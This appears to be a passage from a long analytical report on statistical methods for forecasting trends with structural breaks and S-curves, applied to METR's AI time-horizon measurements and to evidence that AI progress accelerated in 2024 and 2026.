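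Later tests allow for an unknown break date. The CUSUM test, which Brown, Durbin and Evans published in 1975, adds up a model's successive forecast errors. The total wanders around zero while the model holds, and drifts steadily in one direction after the average shifts. Donald Andrews's 1993 test tries every candidate date and compares the strongest result with a stricter threshold. For a single slope, the threshold is about three standard errors instead of two, which would raise the 16 observations in the example to 36. Analysts usually exclude dates in the first and last 15% of the data, because they leave too little data on one side. The search may therefore exclude a recent break, which is the kind that matters most for a forecast.

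Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the approach to several breaks at once. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) included this method in a large set of simulations, where the true break dates were known, in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*. In series of 100 observations with a large break at the 75th, the average estimated date was 62. Some of that gap probably comes from runs in which the method found no break, but the early dates still caused forecasts meant to use only data from after the break to include a good deal of earlier data.

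### How much old data to use

Pesaran and Timmermann showed that forecasters who suspect a break are often wrong to discard all the data from before it. Including the older data biases the estimate towards the old slope but also reduces the effect of noise. For a while after the break, the reduction in noise can outweigh the bias.

In the example with K = 0.3 and d = 0.15, an average of the first four changes after the break has a standard error of 0.15. The old slope is also wrong by 0.15, so the two estimates are equally accurate. Averaging the four new changes with the last four old ones reduces the typical error to 0.13. Old data become less useful as new data arrive, and with 16 new changes it is best to keep only about two old ones. Pesaran and Timmermann derived the same pattern for a more general model. Old data help most when the break is small, few observations have come in since,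 and the series has become noisier.

So a forecaster shouldn't wait for a significant test result before giving weight to a possible new slope. From the fifth observation on, the new data alone give a better estimate on average than the old slope, but the difference between the two slopes won't reach two standard errors until about the sixteenth. This assumes that a break occurred. A forecaster who reacts to every apparent bend will react to many that are only noise.

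### Robust forecasts and averaged windows

Several methods reduce the forecast errors caused by a break without requiring anyone to date it. The simplest is to replace the long-run average growth rate with the latest period's growth. These forecasts are no longer biased one period after a slope change, but they include all of the latest shock. If the trend has not changed, the expected squared error one period ahead is 2K², about twice that of a forecast using a well-estimated average.

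This robust forecast does better than keeping the old slope only if d is larger than K, that is, if the slope changes by more than one period's typical noise. In the running example the change isn't that large, and the robust forecast's squared error is 60% larger than the old trend's. The robust forecast would also do worse for solar, because the entire annual decline was smaller than a typical shock.

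Clements and Hendry, working with a colleague, compared such methods on British data from the recession that began in 2008. For economic growth, the models that had fitted the past best made very large errors, while versions adjusted with recent data avoided the worst of them. The same kind of adjustment did not help with unemployment, which the ordinary models forecast well throughout. Output fell by 6%, but unemployment rose only from 5.5% to 8%. One likely reason is that the Bank of England's sharp interest rate cuts offset much of the effect of lower growth. Two closely related quantities therefore needed different methods in the same recession, and forecasters would have had to know in advance which method suited each.

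Averaging across estimation windows is a milder remedy. The forecaster estimates the slope from the last 5 observations, the last 6, the last 7 and so on, and averages the resulting forecasts. Recent observations appear in every window and the oldest only in the longest, so older data get gradually less weight. In Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations, this worked well for small breaks, which are hard to date. For large breaks, it was generally better to estimate the date first. When there was no break, averaging without estimating a break date raised the squared error by only 2% or 3% compared with using all the data.

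That protects against a break in the trend with little loss of accuracy if none occurs, but the simulated series had 100 to 200 observations and the forecasts were for one step ahead. Many technology records are shorter than 40 years, and people want forecasts for decades. In Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, longer windows gave smaller errors, which also suggests that for technology costs, averaging out noise has usually helped more than adapting quickly.

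### The ceiling of an S-curve

A change of curve raises a further problem when growth will eventually level off. The logistic curve can be written as

x(t) = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where L is the ceiling, r is the initial growth rate and t₀ is the midpoint, when x reaches half the ceiling. Long before the midpoint, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, and the curve is almost exactly

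x(t) ≈ L · e^(−r·t₀) · e^(rt)

This is exponential growth. The ceiling and the midpoint appear only in the product L · e^(−r·t₀), so the data can determine that product but not the ceiling or the midpoint separately. If a technology doubles every two years, a curve with twice the ceiling and a midpoint two years later has the same early path, as does one with ten times the ceiling and a midpoint less than seven years later.

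A logistic curve separates slowly from the matching exponential. The percentage by which it falls below the exponential equals the percentage of its ceiling it has reached, so at 5% of the ceiling it is 5% below. If the ceiling is ten times higher, the curve is only 0.5% below at the same level. To tell these cases apart, a forecaster has to detect a gap of 4.5% in data whose annual shocks may be 15%.

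The same problem arises in biological models of growth. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022) derives the result above and concludes that early data cannot identify the ceiling. In *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021), observations from the early and middle parts of a logistic curve identify the ceiling in principle, but the range of plausible values is extremely wide. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) finds that S-curves often fit past data impressively but still forecast poorly unless the data extend from before the midpoint to after it. By then the fastest growth is over, and a forecast of the ceiling is much less useful.

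Standard S-curve fits tend to underestimate the ceiling, and Wagenvoort's thesis proposes a correction. The forecaster fits an S-curve to the data, uses it to simulate many artificial histories, fits a new curve to each, and measures how far the new ceiling estimates fall below the ceiling used in the simulations. That shortfall shows how much to raise the original estimate. The method works because standard fits estimate the growth rate and the noise with little bias, even when they get the ceiling wrong. For solar power and electric cars, the corrected estimates imply that strong growth will continue.

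Correcting the bias still leaves the forecast uncertain. Forecasters can narrow the range with information from outside the series, such as the number of potential users or the record of similar technologies, but the result then depends partly on how they use that information. The thesis and the later working paper both draw on the 120 mature technologies and reach similar central forecasts for solar power in 2050, but the top of the 90% range is 470 petawatt-hours in the thesis and 290 in the paper. AI forecasts face the same difficulty. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to capability data but accepted that the data alone could not rule out continued exponential growth.

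## One AI capability trend and the different forecasts it supports

Ge and colleagues took their capability data from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Many AI forecasts start from METR's series of these measurements. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, calling the series "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The series is short and METR has revised it more than once, so it supports widely different forecasts.

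### From timed tasks to a trend line

METR starts with a set of self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score automatically. The shortest take a person seconds and the longest more than a day. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals, who average about five years' experience, to do each task as quickly as they can. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean (an average taken on a logarithmic scale) of the successful times. METR then gives each AI model tools and runs it six times on every task.

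For each model, METR fits a logistic curve that relates success to task length. If p is the probability that the model completes a task that takes a human t minutes, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = β(log₂ h − log₂ t)

When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The slope β measures how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If β is 0.6, the model completes 35% of tasks twice as long as h and 23% of tasks four times as long, and its 80% horizon is about a fifth of its 50% horizon. This logistic curve describes one model at one moment, so it isn't evidence about whether progress over time follows an S-curve.

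A 50% success rate rarely means an even chance on each task. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon also measures how long the tasks take people, not how long the AI works. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

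In the last step, METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date, and the slope gives the doubling time. METR doesn't use release dates to estimate the horizons, so the exponential growth is a finding rather than an assumption of the method, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

### Several doubling times from one chart

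METR published its first results in March 2025. The horizon had doubled about every 7 months since 2019, and the line fitted closely (R² = 0.98). METR predicted that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* updated the original estimates. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, which brought the total from 170 to 228. It re-tested 14 models, all released in 2023 or later, and kept its old estimates for earlier models.

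| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The brackets give 95% intervals. The choice of starting year changes the estimated doubling time more than the revision does. Using all the data gives about six and a half months, and using only models since 2024 gives about three.

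Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, two and a half months after Opus 4.5, whose horizon was a little over 5 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the newer model's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Starting from Opus 4.5's horizon, the 196-day doubling time implies about 7 hours by Opus 4.6's release, and the 89-day doubling time implies about 9. The 12-hour estimate is higher than both, but both are inside the interval, so the measurement was too imprecise to show which rate was right.

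In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was the next update, published in November, and used a new set that included much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon was doubling roughly every 110 days.

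### Two years from the same starting point

Every forecast in the table below starts from Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes in late November 2025. Three rows use the doubling times that METR reported in January 2026. In the fourth, the first doubling takes 131 days, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

Some evidence suggested that the doubling time keeps getting shorter. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. The change from 2024 to 2025 implies that each doubling took about 13% less time than the one before, a slightly faster decline than the table assumes.

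| Assumption | November 2026 | November 2027 | Reaches a working month (167 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 196 days | 19 hours | 70 hours | July 2028 |
| Doubling every 131 days | 37 hours | 250 hours | September 2027 |
| 131 days at first, each doubling 10% shorter | 46 hours | 1,100 hours | May 2027 |
| Doubling every 89 days | 92 hours | 1,600 hours | February 2027 |

After two years, the forecasts range from less than two working weeks to about 40 working weeks, a 22-fold difference. The dates when they reach one working month differ by about 17 months, which is easier to plan around.

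If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 1,310 days, so this forecast, unlike the others, gives an infinite horizon in mid-2029. That can't be literally true, so the assumption must fail before then, but the curve doesn't show when. METR's original paper compared a straight line, an exponential and a hyperbola, which also becomes infinite at a finite date. The exponential fitted much better than the other two, but those data ended in March 2025.

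The starting value is uncertain too. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. At a doubling time of 131 days, starting from the bottom of that range delays every milestone by four months, and starting from the top brings it forward by five.

After one year, GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of about 40 hours, or one working week, is slightly above the 131-day forecast, twice the 196-day forecast and less than half the 89-day forecast. The 131-day rate has been the most accurate so far. The 89-day rate has been the least accurate, though the 196-day forecast was too low by nearly as large a factor. The comparison is rough because METR measured the two models on different sets of tasks.

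### The case for a plateau

Ge and colleagues published their alternative in February 2026. They used the original 170 tasks and METR's estimates for 15 leading models, the latest of them OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025. METR had considered an S-curve and put its inflection point, where growth in minutes per month is fastest, far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve, specifically a logistic function of time, and found an inflection on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

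A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. Models released in the months around June 2025 had horizons of 94 to 138 minutes in these data, so the fitted ceiling must be between three and five hours.

Their second model divides ability into two parts. One is the base model, which improves with more training data and larger size. The other is reasoning, which developers add by training the model to work through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI released the first such model, o1-preview, in September 2024. The model multiplies the two:

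h = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

Here γ₁ and γ₂ are constants, and the reasoning term is zero for models without that training. Each part follows its own sigmoid, with a fitted inflection point of 21 November 2024 for the base part and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, base ability was levelling off when reasoning arrived, and reasoning kept the total rising. Horizons would flatten once reasoning also levelled off, unless developers found another advance as important.

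Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about a simplified version of the model that multiplies several sigmoids with evenly spaced inflections. Total ability grows exponentially at first, then by a smaller percentage each time another component levels off, and stops growing after the last one does. The theorem explains how a series of separate technologies can look like a single exponential, but not how growth could accelerate, because percentage growth in the simplified version can only fall. Growth can accelerate in the fitted model because its reasoning term switches on partway through.

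They compared the curves by their mean squared error, in minutes squared. Taking the square root gives a typical miss in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Two-part model with sigmoids | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two-part model with flexible splines | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Two-part model with exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

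The single sigmoid's lead is less impressive than it looks, because Ge and colleagues chose its parameters to minimise this error measure, whereas METR's line minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon. An error measured in minutes also depends almost entirely on the most recent models. A 10% error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon of about 173 minutes adds ten times as much squared error as predicting double GPT-4's horizon of about 5 minutes. The sigmoid therefore mostly describes the models of 2025, when horizons happened to rise by a fairly steady number of minutes per month. All the curves were also scored on the data used to fit them, and the two-part model has more parameters than METR's line.

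Ge and colleagues acknowledge these problems. They say the comparison between curves isn't fair and that continued exponential growth is plausible. Their stated goal is to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, "not to establish a rigorous forecast of our own." They also ask people to check later which curves gave the more accurate forecasts.

### How the plateau forecasts did

The data used to fit the sigmoid did not include METR's measurement of Opus 4.5, which went online in December 2025. On the same 170 tasks, the model's horizon was 289 minutes, close to the top of the range for the sigmoid's ceiling. This was only weak evidence against the sigmoid because the interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. Opus 4.6 was stronger evidence against it, since even the bottom of that model's interval, about 318 minutes, was above the ceiling. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week is about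 ten times the ceiling.

The two-part model stayed consistent with the data for longer. Its forecast stays close to METR's original exponential until about 3 July 2026, when that exponential reaches only about five hours, and then flattens. Neither part of the model can quite double after its own inflection, so the forecast can never go much above 20 hours. The interval for Opus 4.6 was still consistent with that limit, but a horizon of 40 hours is not. The forecast could be right only if METR's latest figure is at least twice the true value and the forecast curve has already reached its limit.

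METR's original exponential missed in the same direction as the plateau model, and in mid-2026 its error was about as large. The data therefore count against the plateau dates that Ge and colleagues estimated, but they don't confirm the original seven-month doubling time either.

Ge and colleagues' broader claim, that growth would flatten without another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning, is harder to test. A defender of the model could say that such a breakthrough has since happened, and the model doesn't define what counts as one. An S-curve with a much higher ceiling would also fit the new data. METR doesn't fit S-curves, partly because early data give such a poor estimate of the ceiling. That is a good reason to distrust a fitted ceiling, but it isn't evidence that the ceiling is far away.

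### Changing the tasks changes the trend

The January revision shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, although the AI models had not changed. Over two years, the revised estimate implies 48-fold growth, compared with 21-fold under the earlier one.

The trend became steeper because the estimated horizons of older models fell and those of newer models rose. The estimates fell by 57% and 35% for two versions of GPT-4, and rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Opus 4.5. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and that the new set is better overall. It had no rigid rule for choosing tasks, so there is no single correct mix for measuring the trend.

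METR also changed the software that runs the tests. This had a smaller effect, although two of the five models it compared did significantly better with the old software. In March 2026 it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. Revisions like these are normal for a new measure, but a forecaster who sees the doubling time fall from one release to the next has to check how much of the change came from the models rather than from the revisions.

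### Long tasks with few human times

Models improve fastest at the long end of the scale, where METR has the least data. The January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them, and the other 26 have estimated times. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of all 228 tasks lack valid measured times.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, tested how much this matters by treating the human times as uncertain and carrying that uncertainty through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less robust. A systematic error in human times as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to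 47%.

These results are consistent. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor, which leaves the slope of the line unchanged but shifts the date at which models reach a working month. At a doubling time of 131 days, a factor of 2.3 shifts that date by more than five months. The slope would change if the factor grew with task length. That could happen if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data from METR.

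The estimates also become less precise as models saturate the task set. To locate the point of 50% success, METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes. Once a model completes nearly all of them, the logistic curve crosses 50% near or beyond the longest task, and a few results can change the estimate substantially. With the original tasks, the top of Opus 4.5's interval was 4.4 times the central estimate. The additional long tasks reduced that ratio to 2.3, but it was above five again for Opus 4.6 a few months later.

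New tasks can restore the range, but someone has to time people doing them. Paying several professionals to spend a week on each task is expensive, and according to Faisal, most of the human times in the November set are estimates. The measurement of GPT-6 Astra therefore depends heavily on how accurately experts can estimate the time a task takes people.

### Unequal steps

Reading the chart as a steady trend also assumes that every tenfold increase is an equal advance, so that going from 3 minutes to 30 is as large a step as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They estimated each task's difficulty from which models completed it, then compared that difficulty with how long the task takes humans.

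Over most of the range, difficulty rose in proportion to the logarithm of the time humans take, as METR's method assumes, but between about 2 and 30 minutes it hardly rose at all. A model that could do a 3-minute task was close to being able to do a 30-minute one, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than the next tenfold increase. Allowing for this flat stretch improved predictions on tasks left out of the fitting, and changed the time horizons mainly for models around the level of GPT-4.

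Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They also found that METR's estimates almost exactly match a general score for each model's ability (R² = 0.996), and match it more closely than their own corrected horizons do. METR's straight line may therefore describe ability on these tasks better than it describes human hours. This is mildly reassuring about the past trend, but less so about what the trend will mean in future. The next flat or steep stretch could lie beyond a day, where hardly any data exist, and would make horizons jump or stall even if ability kept rising at the same pace.

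In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) makes the more general objection that AI capability has no scale on which each unit is the same amount of improvement, as each degree is for temperature. Claims that AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall need such a scale. The objection therefore applies when people treat the shape of the horizon curve as the shape of AI progress in general. One can still forecast when models will reach a 167-hour horizon, because METR can measure the horizon and score the forecast.

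### Work that a program cannot score

METR says an 8-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a professional's day of work. Its tasks come with clear instructions, need no background knowledge of a project and have results that a program can check. They resemble work a new hire or freelancer could do in that time. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. In March 2026, METR reported that many code changes that pass the tests of SWE-bench, a popular programming benchmark, would not be good enough for a real project to accept.

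METR found that time horizons in other fields follow similar exponential trends but at very different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If only the level differs, a forecaster can apply the software trend to other work by adding a delay. A field where horizons are a hundred times shorter than in software would be about 6.6 doublings behind, or nearly two and a half years at a doubling time of 131 days.

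Whether a delay is enough depends on whether harder-to-check work improves at the same rate. The November update included a few tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems for METR's researchers to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of the designs useful, and that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Faisal reports that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. Two judgement tasks are too few to estimate a doubling time.

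*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a similar test at Epoch AI. Six models attempted real tasks from the organisation, and none met the standard it expects of employees. The six included the two models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale that Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) is the most direct challenge to adding a delay. Naam used internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate 80% horizons for the tasks their staff give to AI. According to Faisal's summary, these horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart for the same models were 33 and 41 times as long.

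The size of that gap is uncertain because Naam did not have METR measurements for these models and inferred their horizons from ECI scores. Some of the tasks that staff hand over may also be impossible, which would lower the success rate for reasons unrelated to task length. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation implies. If the gap stays fixed at 33 times, it would delay a forecast by about 22 months at the 131-day doubling time. If the gap keeps growing, the horizon for real work has a longer doubling time than METR's trend, and adding a fixed delay to that trend won't forecast it correctly. Four months of data from one company are not enough to tell which is happening.

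## Whether AI progress has sped up, and why

METR's estimated doubling time got shorter partly because METR changed its tasks, so we can't tell from that series alone whether AI is improving faster than it used to. Three other sources show signs of a speed-up, but at different dates: Epoch AI's tests of four capability measures for a change of pace, METR's examination of Anthropic's internal data, and OpenAI's published figures on how well its models predict text. Researchers disagree about the cause. Some of the proposed causes would last only a year or two, while AI's own contribution to research could keep raising the pace.

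### The break in 2024

No single benchmark can track AI progress for long, because early models score near zero on hard benchmarks and later models score near 100% on easy ones. The ECI avoids this problem by estimating each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. Models evaluated on both an easy benchmark and a harder one link the two, so the ECI can place models on one scale even if they were never evaluated on the same benchmark.

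Epoch AI built a similar index for mathematics from results on individual questions. In its formula, a model of ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the question's difficulty and a measures how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. If a is 1 and the model's ability equals the question's difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. One more unit of ability raises its success rate to 73%, and another raises it to 88%. To match the ECI, Epoch AI rescaled the results so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. "Twice as fast" on such an index means twice as many points a year, and the formula determines how far apart the points are.

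In a study published in April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola, on the ECI, the mathematics index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured the curve's error on the next six months of results, then added one more observation and repeated the process. Because this hindcast tests each curve on results it was not fitted to, a flexible curve does not score better merely by fitting the earlier data closely.

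Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 on every measure except WeirdML. The best forecasts came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. The conclusion held when Epoch AI included only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases, and when it adjusted for companies releasing models more often.

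The shape of the acceleration is less certain. Several continuously upward-bending curves fit the data nearly as well as the two lines, so the pace could have increased once, in 2024, or it could be rising continuously. The two-line fit also benefits from hindsight, because nobody could have sorted models into these groups before reasoning models existed.

The word "reasoning" also covers several changes that came within a few months of each other. Companies used more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and their models began to write out their reasoning and use more computing power on each answer. Epoch AI's comparison can't separate the effects of these changes.

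The agreement between the measures is weaker evidence than it seems. They cover many of the same AI models, and the ECI and the mathematics index both draw on Epoch AI's benchmark results. All three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. A single straight line fitted the results best on WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. Companies have not focused their training on such conditions. Progress on WeirdML may have been steady, or the year or so of results from before reasoning models may be too short to show a break.

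The unusually easy stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found in the time-horizon scale probably does not explain the acceleration. Leading models covered most of it before reasoning models arrived, so the stretch probably made the earlier progress look faster than it was.

### Anthropic's pace in 2026

A later speed-up appears in one company's data. Anthropic invited METR to review its internal data and interview its staff, according to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks on the work between August and October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI inside the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*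 (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, which also covers models the company has not released. METR compared the growth of AECI scores before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
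|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

At 1.9 times the earlier rate, Anthropic made nearly as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier rate. The confidence interval covers noise around the fitted trend, and the wider range shows how much the estimate depends on choices about how to fit that trend. METR says it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

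METR has two possible explanations for the lower estimate of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the other developers' scores would be misleading.

Much of the argument about the chart concerns Claude Mythos, a family of models larger than Anthropic's Opus family. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change in pace, since a larger model can produce such a jump without the next one arriving any sooner. Mowshowitz argues that the internal models rule out this explanation. Including the most recent internal models also raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

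But the internal models don't rule out a jump combined with a smaller change of slope. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate fits quite well. It also notes that two of the internal models have the same dates as public ones, and infers that they are different versions of the same pretrained models. If so, the chart contains fewer independent observations than it seems to, which matters because there is only about a year of data after October 2025.

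METR relied on more than this chart, but readers can't check the rest. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR also says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so even the full evidence would not have settled everything.

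METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledges that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies. But Mowshowitz says METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, so they were probably not just confirming what they already believed.

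METR also guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration, and calls this judgement substantially uncertain. By that guess, if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI contributed 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and without AI the pace would have been about 1.2 times the old one. The narrower interval around 1.9 doesn't apply to the 80% figure, because that figure is a judgement about causes.

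### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI's data cover pretraining, an earlier stage of a model's development. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in huge amounts of text. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so higher probabilities for the correct tokens mean a lower loss.

In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 base models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on the same set of its own code that it had kept out of their training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to these losses. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. With loss measured in natural logarithms, perplexity (the exponential of the loss) fell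 by about 2% a year before the break and 14% a year after.

Under standard scaling laws, the loss should fall by a little less each year if effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power, grows steadily. This is because the part of the loss above a fixed floor shrinks by a constant percentage with each tenfold increase in effective compute. A steeper fall means that effective compute began to grow much faster, or that OpenAI started using improvements it had not used before.

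The sevenfold figure needs careful interpretation because the earlier slope was so close to zero. Averaged over the whole period since 2022, loss fell by roughly 0.045 a year, and the recent rate is about three and a half times that. METR's own estimates range from about fourfold to tenfold, depending on how it fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

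The measurements are also in doubt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact, and that OpenAI admits its test set is small. Mowshowitz thinks an artefact unlikely. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, and without a correction the chart would understate progress after GPT-4. The old trend would then look too flat, and the ratio of seven would be too high. But that change came long before 2026, so it can't explain the steep fall among the recent models.

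Pretraining loss also excludes much of what makes a model capable. It doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later in training (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Loss barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while OpenAI's models became far more capable.

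The reverse happened in 2026, when loss fell much faster but neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index, the MCI, sped up at the corresponding time. According to Techkoll, METR offered a tentative explanation on 5 December in a research note that had less review than its full reports. Models also differ in how well they use long outputs, for instance to reason before answering. Improvements in that skill could have raised benchmark scores in earlier years while loss hardly changed. If pretraining began to contribute more just as those improvements slowed, overall capability could have kept growing at the same rate. Ge and colleagues' two-part model behaves similarly when reasoning takes over from base ability.

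Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years. The two companies measured loss on different data, so a forecaster can compare when their trends changed but not how much.

### Gains that a company gets only once

The blogger nostalgebraist argues that Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 may be a delayed version of the 2024 speed-up. The comment, posted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) after METR's assessment, separates the ECI by company. In this account, the overall trend broke in 2024 mainly because OpenAI's pace roughly doubled around the arrival of reasoning models. OpenAI then led the field for a time, so its trend and the overall one were almost the same.

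Anthropic's models had no break in 2024 like OpenAI's. Their pace roughly doubled in late 2025, and the change is visible in the ordinary ECI without any internal models. nostalgebraist finds only one doubling at each company, not two across the whole field, which would have made progress four times as fast as before 2024. Large-scale reinforcement learning could explain both companies' doublings. Few people attributed OpenAI's earlier break to AI doing research, because AI agents were not yet good enough.

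Reinforcement learning could plausibly produce a temporary gain. Suppose it starts at 1% of a company's training compute, and the total grows fourfold a year. If the company also raises reinforcement learning's share tenfold each year, the compute for it grows 40-fold a year. After two years, reinforcement learning uses all the training compute, and from then on its compute can grow no faster than the total.

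The forum post *METR Time Horizons* used this reasoning after METR's January 2026 revision. It estimated that time horizons had recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure, a doubling roughly every 110 days, is still about tenfold a year. The slowdown had not appeared by then, though the prediction also covers 2027.

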